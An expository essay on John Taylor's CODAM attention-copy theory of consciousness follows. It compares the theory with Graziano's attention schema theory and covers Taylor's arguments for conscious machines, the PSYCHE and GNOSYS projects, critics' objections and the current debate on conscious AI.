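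Schizophrenia might seem to offer a test, because a damaged copy should disturb the sense of self. In 1978 Irwin Feinberg suggested that failures of corollary discharge lead patients to mistake their own thoughts and actions for someone else's. Taylor applied CODAM to the loss of self in a 2011 paper and in a 2013 chapter, *Understanding the mental disease of schizophrenia*, adding a role for dopamine and acetylcholine, chemicals that regulate activity across the brain. *A primer on corollary discharges* reports evidence of abnormal copies in patients' eye movements, finger movements and speech. In more than a dozen studies, patients or young people at high risk showed less suppression of the auditory cortex than normal while talking. *Corollary discharge and efference copy mechanisms in schizophrenia and controls* (Liermann-Koch, Thielen and colleagues, 2025) used tones that people triggered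 themselves.

These studies concern copies of movement commands, so they do not test Taylor's proposal about attention. They are also mainly about agency, the sense of having caused something, rather than ownership. A patient who hears his own inner speech as a stranger's voice has lost the sense of producing it, but he does not doubt that he is the one hearing it.

### Attention schema theory

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano began to develop attention schema theory in 2010. Like Taylor, he treats attention as a competition among signals and draws on control engineering. He compares his theory to the body schema, a simplified model of the body's shape and position that helps the brain move an arm without representing its bones and tendons. Graziano and Webb (2015) propose in *The attention schema theory* that the brain uses a similar model to control its attention. When a woman attends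 to an apple, her brain represents the apple, herself, and the relation between the two. It represents that relation without neurons or competing signals, as a vague inner grasp that lets her know about the apple and act on it. If asked whether she is aware of the apple, she answers from this simplified model, and so describes something in her head that has no obvious physical properties.

Taylor's copy contains much less information than Graziano's schema. It only duplicates the command to move attention, so it can indicate where attention is going but not what attention is or does. CODAM's forward model is the closest match to the schema, but it predicts the attended part of the world, whereas the schema describes the process of attending.

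This difference affects how each theory can explain pure consciousness. Taylor's owner signal has no content, but a schema always has some because it is a description. Graziano could answer that a meditator's brain keeps describing its own attention while representing hardly any object, so the meditator would sincerely report being aware of nothing. On this view the state would not really be empty, though the meditator might be unable to tell.

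Taylor and Graziano were also trying to explain different things. Taylor took ownership to be a real feature of experience and looked for the signal that constitutes it. In *The Attention Schema Theory*, an article for engineers, Graziano (2017) asks why a brain claims to have subjective experience and is so certain that it does. He thinks the claim is all there is to explain. This avoids the objection raised against Taylor since Salt's letter, that a machine with the right circuit might still feel nothing. Graziano would reply that such a machine would be convinced that it felt something, and that people are in the same position. Anyone who thinks pain is more than the belief that one is in pain will find this unsatisfying, and will think Taylor at least addressed the right problem.

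An experiment could help decide between CODAM and attention schema theory. According to Graziano and Webb, a person who attends to something without awareness lacks an accurate model of that attention, so attention should still work but be less well controlled. In Taylor's masking simulation, the copy was almost the same for missed and seen objects, so the early control of attention should be equally good in both cases. Graziano and Webb reviewed experiments that separated attention from awareness, and at least some suggested a loss of control without awareness. This favours attention schema theory only slightly, because CODAM also predicts trouble later, when the monitor compares the goal with a working memory buffer that does not contain the object.

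A schema can also represent another person's attention, which a copy cannot do, because one brain has no access to another's commands. Researchers have tested both uses of a schema in artificial networks. In 2021 Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to catch a moving object by tracking it with a spotlight of attention. The agent learned the task with a schema of the spotlight, and its performance dropped sharply when they disabled the schema. In 2024 Farrell, Ziman and Graziano found that a schema made a network better at judging other networks' attention and made its own attention easier for them to judge. Pairs of networks with schemas also did better at a joint painting task. In a 2026 position paper, *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues report that adding attention schemas has consistently improved cooperation between artificial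 agents.

These results support Graziano's claim that a schema is useful, but they do not always favour a schema over Taylor's copy. Normandale and colleagues note that in some of the studies the agents receive a direct visual signal of their own and others' attention. A signal showing where an agent is currently attending resembles Taylor's copy at least as much as it resembles a rich description of attention. Better control of an agent's own attention would therefore fit either theory, but better judgement of others' attention fits only Graziano's.

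Normandale and colleagues also propose a test for large AI models. Researchers would look for an internal variable that represents the model's own attention, disturb it, and check whether both the model's priorities and its reports about itself change in predictable ways. Normandale and colleagues do not claim that passing the test would show that a model has experiences. Taylor's copy should meet the condition about priorities, since disturbing it would disrupt the control of attention. The condition about self-reports is harder to meet. A person who says "this pain is mine" must be drawing on some information in the brain, and in CODAM the owner signal has no content that could supply that information.

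## Why did Taylor think a conscious machine could be built, and how far did he get?

Taylor was writing about the future of minds before he had either of his theories of consciousness. His popular book *The Shape of Minds to Come* came out in 1971, two years before the relational theory, and he published another, *The Mind: A User's Manual*, in 2006. He made his case for machine minds most directly in the 1995 newspaper article that also set out the relational mind. The article argues that a machine can model the human mind, and suggests more tentatively that such a machine might itself be conscious. The argument runs roughly as follows:

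1. The best-known argument that no machine can model the mind, which draws on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, fails.
2. Brain scans and recordings will yield flow charts of mental operations.
3. The relational mind, with its self-monitoring module, can use these findings to describe any content of inner experience in physical terms.
4. A machine can therefore model the human mind.

### The reply to Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

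Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. His example amounts to "These rules cannot prove this sentence." If the rules could prove it, they would prove something false. Consistent rules therefore cannot prove it, so it is true. Around 1960 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that people can see that the sentence is true but a machine bound by the rules cannot, so no machine can match a mind. The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

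Taylor thought the argument depended on what it means to "understand" that the sentence is true, and complained that Penrose would not define the word. He took it to mean the human creative act, which he considered partly conscious and partly unconscious. In his account, a mathematician first works hard and consciously on a problem, acquiring relevant knowledge. An unconscious process then tests many alternatives against a general sense, built from experience, of what a solution should be like. Taylor saw no reason in principle why a machine with both levels of processing could not do the same. Since the unconscious level need not hold consistent beliefs, he concluded that Gödel's theorem does not limit it.

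The theorem does apply only to consistent systems, and the statements that a machine accepts as true must be consistent for it to apply. A computer with faultless arithmetic can still simulate a network that accepts contradictory statements. Penrose could answer that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and he thought that no machine could match their corrected judgement. Taylor did not address this argument in the article. Even if his reply succeeds, it only removes an objection to machine minds and gives no reason to expect them.

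In his letter to the paper, D. W. Salt questioned whether a machine's processing could divide into conscious and unconscious parts, and thought Taylor's treatment of creativity simplistic. Taylor replied that researchers were beginning to draw this division in models of subliminal processing. In experiments on such processing, a word shown too briefly to notice can still influence the response to a later word. Taylor's thesis was that the brain's neural structures are sufficient for creativity, and he stressed that it could be tested. Researchers can check whether a network solves problems that nobody taught it to solve. This would not show that either level of the network was conscious, however. A modeller can separate activity that supports a report from activity that does not, but Salt could still ask whether the machine experiences any of it.

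### PSYCHE and the question of rights

Taylor qualified his comparison with the electron after conceding that his model would describe experience without being it. Teams in Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland were developing a project called PSYCHE, which would simulate his model of global brain activity on a large parallel computer and compare the results with recordings from conscious people. Taylor thought studying PSYCHE's responses, "especially if it were constructed in hardware", might yield better criteria for human and animal consciousness. He added that PSYCHE might even end up self-conscious, and wrote that whether it would then have legal rights might be a serious question for the next century.

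This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the concession. If a model only describes its object, then even a perfect PSYCHE would not be conscious, just as a model of the electron has no electric charge. If running the model could produce self-consciousness, Taylor needed to say how it differs from other models, and his only hint is the remark about hardware. He was still planning a large simulation nine years later, in his 2004 slides, where he put "build it" first in his programme of future work. He intended to run the simulation on a cluster or grid of computers, and listed CODAM and models of the cerebellum, hippocampus, prefrontal cortex and limbic system as ready to include.

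### The CODAM version

By then Taylor had a more specific idea of what a conscious machine would need. He presented it in "Through Machine Attention to Machine Consciousness", a chapter in *Artificial Consciousness* (Chella and Manzotti, 2007), which grew out of a 2005 workshop in Agrigento, Sicily. Taylor wanted a machine with an inner life, whereas Vincenzo Tagliasco, who wrote the opening chapter, was content with one that appeared conscious because it behaved as a conscious human does.

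According to *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a collective review of the book, Taylor's chapter requires a conscious machine to have conscious content, a pre-reflective self and control of its attention. He thought a system's representations could mean something to it only if it had a pre-reflective self. An image classifier can label a photograph "apple", but on Taylor's view the label means nothing to the classifier because nothing in it owns the label. In CODAM, the buffer that holds the attention copy signal would supply the owner.

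Taylor thought other models of machine consciousness relied on self-management. He started from attention instead because, as he argued in the 2004 slides, self-management depends on the prefrontal cortex, and people who lose the prefrontal cortex remain conscious. This objection is reasonable, but CODAM also places its goals module in the prefrontal cortex. Taylor would have to say that a striking stimulus can still direct these patients' attention without prefrontal goals.

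The chapter ends with a list of issues for anyone who tries to implement the model. Taylor, in *Towards an Autonomous Computationally Intelligent Cognitive System*, the slides for a 2006 tutorial, described six problems with existing autonomous machines and proposed that attention could help with all of them:

| Problem | Taylor's proposed solution |
|---|---|
| Handling many sensors in real time | Filter out distracters |
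| Noticing what matters in the surroundings | Attend to what is important |
| Surviving damage or loss of parts | Spread the work over many neurons |
| Managing itself | Let the machine's own goals direct attention |
| Adapting to different users | Train it with each user |
| Computing fast enough | Build it in very small-scale hardware |

Only some of these solutions come from attention. Spreading work over many neurons makes a network robust whether or not it uses attention, and faster chips would help any program.

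Taylor thought a machine could be conscious without a body, because attention can move without any muscles moving. Sensory input would be enough, and the machine would need a body only to act. He thought it would need emotions, however. According to the slides, an autonomous, intelligent machine would be dangerous, and Taylor wanted its developers to give it emotional values and empathy and to guide its development as parents guide a child's, including teaching it "the value of NO".

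### Why hardware?

Taylor also claimed in the 2007 chapter that CODAM would produce consciousness in hardware but not in software. He was more cautious in the tutorial, where he said a machine "may need chip implementation" to become conscious. Aleksander and colleagues call his argument "Searle-like", after the philosopher John Searle, who held that simulating a process does not duplicate it. Searle's example, which appears in Closer To Truth's *AI consciousness*, is that a perfect simulation of a rainstorm would not make anyone wet. Searle did not think consciousness required neurons, just as flying does not require feathers. But he thought a conscious machine must have the right causal powers, as a flying machine must have enough power to overcome gravity.

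Taylor might have defended the claim by appealing to his view that the owner is the copy signal. If the owner is a physical signal, a program that only represents the signal does not contain an owner. A chip with a separate circuit for each module would have a physical signal travelling from its controller to its buffer.

Control is not much like rain, though, because a program that regulates a boiler really does regulate it. While the program runs, the computer's memory holds a physical copy of the command, and that copy affects what the program does next. Taylor would have to explain why the copy on the chip can contribute to experience when this one cannot. He might say that the signals must travel at the same time along separate paths, as they do in the brain, but he would then need a reason to think that the circuit's layout affects experience and not only speed.

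Taylor's own remarks make such a reason harder to find. In the 2007 journal paper on CODAM, he explained that he was modelling the overall flow of information, not individual neurons, and hoped that the models could therefore "be implemented in a number of ways". His example was the crow and the chimpanzee, which reason about equally well although the chimpanzee's cortex has six layers and the crow's has one. This is compatible with the hardware claim, since both brains are hardware. But if two such different brains can implement the model because the flow of information is the same, a computer program with that flow should be able to implement it too. Any further requirement for consciousness would have to come from elsewhere in the theory.

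### The objections of 2008

Aleksander and colleagues thought the hardware argument "too brief to persuade anyone". They also asked why correctly anticipating an input should make it feel like one's own, since people experience unexpected inputs as their own too. For example, someone startled when a balloon unexpectedly bursts behind them still experiences the fright as their own.

CODAM can account for the balloon example. The noise captures attention, and "anticipation" in the model means only that the copy arrives shortly before the content, so the person need not expect anything. But the chapter's evidence does not explain why an early signal should amount to ownership. According to the review, Taylor's chapter used pure consciousness to show that the signal has no content, and the attentional blink and Posner's cueing experiments to show that it anticipates the input. A signal could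 have both properties without being anyone's sense of ownership.

The review's other objection is that Taylor had not explained why a complex thermostat could not implement CODAM. For example, a heating system might be able to warm only one room at a time. Its controller would select the room furthest below its target temperature, ignore readings from the others, and calculate how long to open the valve. It would use a stored copy of the command to predict the temperature before the radiator had warmed up, and correct the command if the prediction was wrong. The reading from the selected room would go into a memory that supplies the display. An engineer could build this system cheaply, and it would have a simple version of each important part of CODAM.

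Pointing out that the system lacks the rich representations of objects that give human experience its content would not let Taylor rule out an owner, because he believed that pure consciousness could exist without content. His hardware requirement does not exclude the system either, because a thermostat is hardware. He could accept that the heating system has some minimal consciousness, or he could add a condition that it fails to meet. The reviewer expected him to add a condition and asked what else CODAM needed to be sufficient for experience, but still considered the model "a very good place to start".

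Taylor does not appear to have published a direct reply. He later wrote two four-page notes for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, *There is more than AI beneath the surface of consciousness* (2010) and *Is consciousness only content, or is there more?* (2011). The second title restates the question on which he disagreed with most theorists of consciousness, and that note cites a paper on schizophrenia and the self.

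### The GNOSYS robot

Taylor's group came closest to building such a machine in GNOSYS, an EU-funded robot project. According to the University of Tübingen's *GNOSYS* page, it ran from August 2004 to August 2007. King's College London coordinated the project and worked on the neural networks, while FORTH, a Greek research institute, designed the overall software. Tübingen worked on vision and navigation, a group in Genoa on movement, and the company Zenon on the robot.

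According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the official aim was an architecture that would let an agent perceive, form concepts, reason and act. Attention would help the agent set priorities, detect novelty and create its own goals. The planned test was outdoor navigation, and the robot would have to learn each new environment before it could serve a user there. In *An Abstraction Architecture for Cognitive Agents*, a description of the project by the partner institute FORTH, the agent reasons by comparing virtual actions and choosing the one with the greatest expected reward.

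The robot was a wheeled platform with a laser rangefinder, infrared sensors, microphones and a gripper arm, connected to its "brain" by Wi-Fi. The visual system imitated the brain's separate routes for recognising objects and locating them. Taylor's group trained it on triangles and squares at 121 starting positions, using a cluster of 56 computers. A goal such as "red square" then strengthened the matching activity, so the network could pick out a square that partly overlapped a triangle. Planned tests included ordering the robot to go to a familiar shape, and then to an unfamiliar one to see how it learned.

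The most ambitious task drew on experiments with Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a piece of wire into a hook to get food. The robot has to get food that it can reach only with a long stick, and it can get the long stick only by using a short one that is within reach. It first imagines reaching for the food with its gripper alone, then with the short stick, and finds that both fail. It then imagines using the long stick, which works, so getting that stick becomes a new goal, and it finds that it can do this with the short stick.

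Taylor's design for this kind of reasoning uses an inverse model controller and a forward model, as CODAM does, but applies them to movements of the body. The controller generates a possible movement, the forward model predicts the result, and the prediction goes back to the controller as if it had happened, while the system blocks the actual movement. Taylor, Kasderidis and colleagues proposed this virtual manipulation of neural activity as a general basis for thinking in machines in *A Basis for Cognitive Machines* (2006).

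By the 2006 tutorial, the group had concentrated on perception, goals and the control of attention, which make up the ballistic part of CODAM. It was still developing working memory and had only begun work on simple reasoning. A buffer for the copy signal appears in a diagram of the full architecture, but not in the results from the robot. The main report on the finished system, *A hierarchical attention-based neural network architecture* (Taylor, Hartley and colleagues, 2009), describes software that attended to objects, formed concepts of them, learned how much reward to expect from each, and reasoned about how to reach the most valuable. The group ran it on a robot and called it an autonomous cognitive system.

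Nobody in the project seems to have claimed that the robot was conscious. Neither the official aims nor the summary of the 2009 report refers to consciousness. In the tutorial, Taylor used consciousness as his example of a goal that had proved harder than people first thought, and said that it needed much more complexity, which might still not be enough without a chip. By the standard of his 2007 chapter, the robot could not have been conscious, because its brain was software. GNOSYS therefore did not test whether CODAM produces an owner, though it did show that attention and internal prediction are useful in a robot.

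### The debate in 2026

Taylor's hardware claim bears on a central disagreement in today's debate about conscious AI, over whether the right computation is enough for consciousness regardless of what carries it out. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that it is not enough, and that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He considers conscious AI unlikely on present paths but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A CODAM chip would be organised like a brain but would not be alive, so it would only partly meet Seth's conditions.

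Experts still disagree about conscious AI, as Schwitzgebel (2026) shows in *AI and Consciousness*. The philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent in 2023, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Seth, Searle and the philosopher Ned Block are among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. Schwitzgebel also points out that Searle and Penrose, Taylor's best-known opponents, directed their doubts at standard twentieth-century computers. Neither therefore ruled out a conscious machine of some other design.

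Schwitzgebel himself thinks that nobody knows, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. He argues in part that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can establish which of ten possible features are essential to consciousness. One is a sense of oneself as the subject of the experience, which Taylor made the core of CODAM. Another is that every experience is about something, which Taylor denied based on the meditators' reports. If Schwitzgebel is right, Taylor could not use introspection or conceptual analysis to show that a machine without an owner signal must lack consciousness.

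They also differ about what building the machines would achieve. Taylor hoped that a working PSYCHE would provide better criteria for consciousness. Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build the machines well before scientists agree on any criteria. He thinks societies will therefore have to decide whether to give the machines rights without knowing whether they feel anything.
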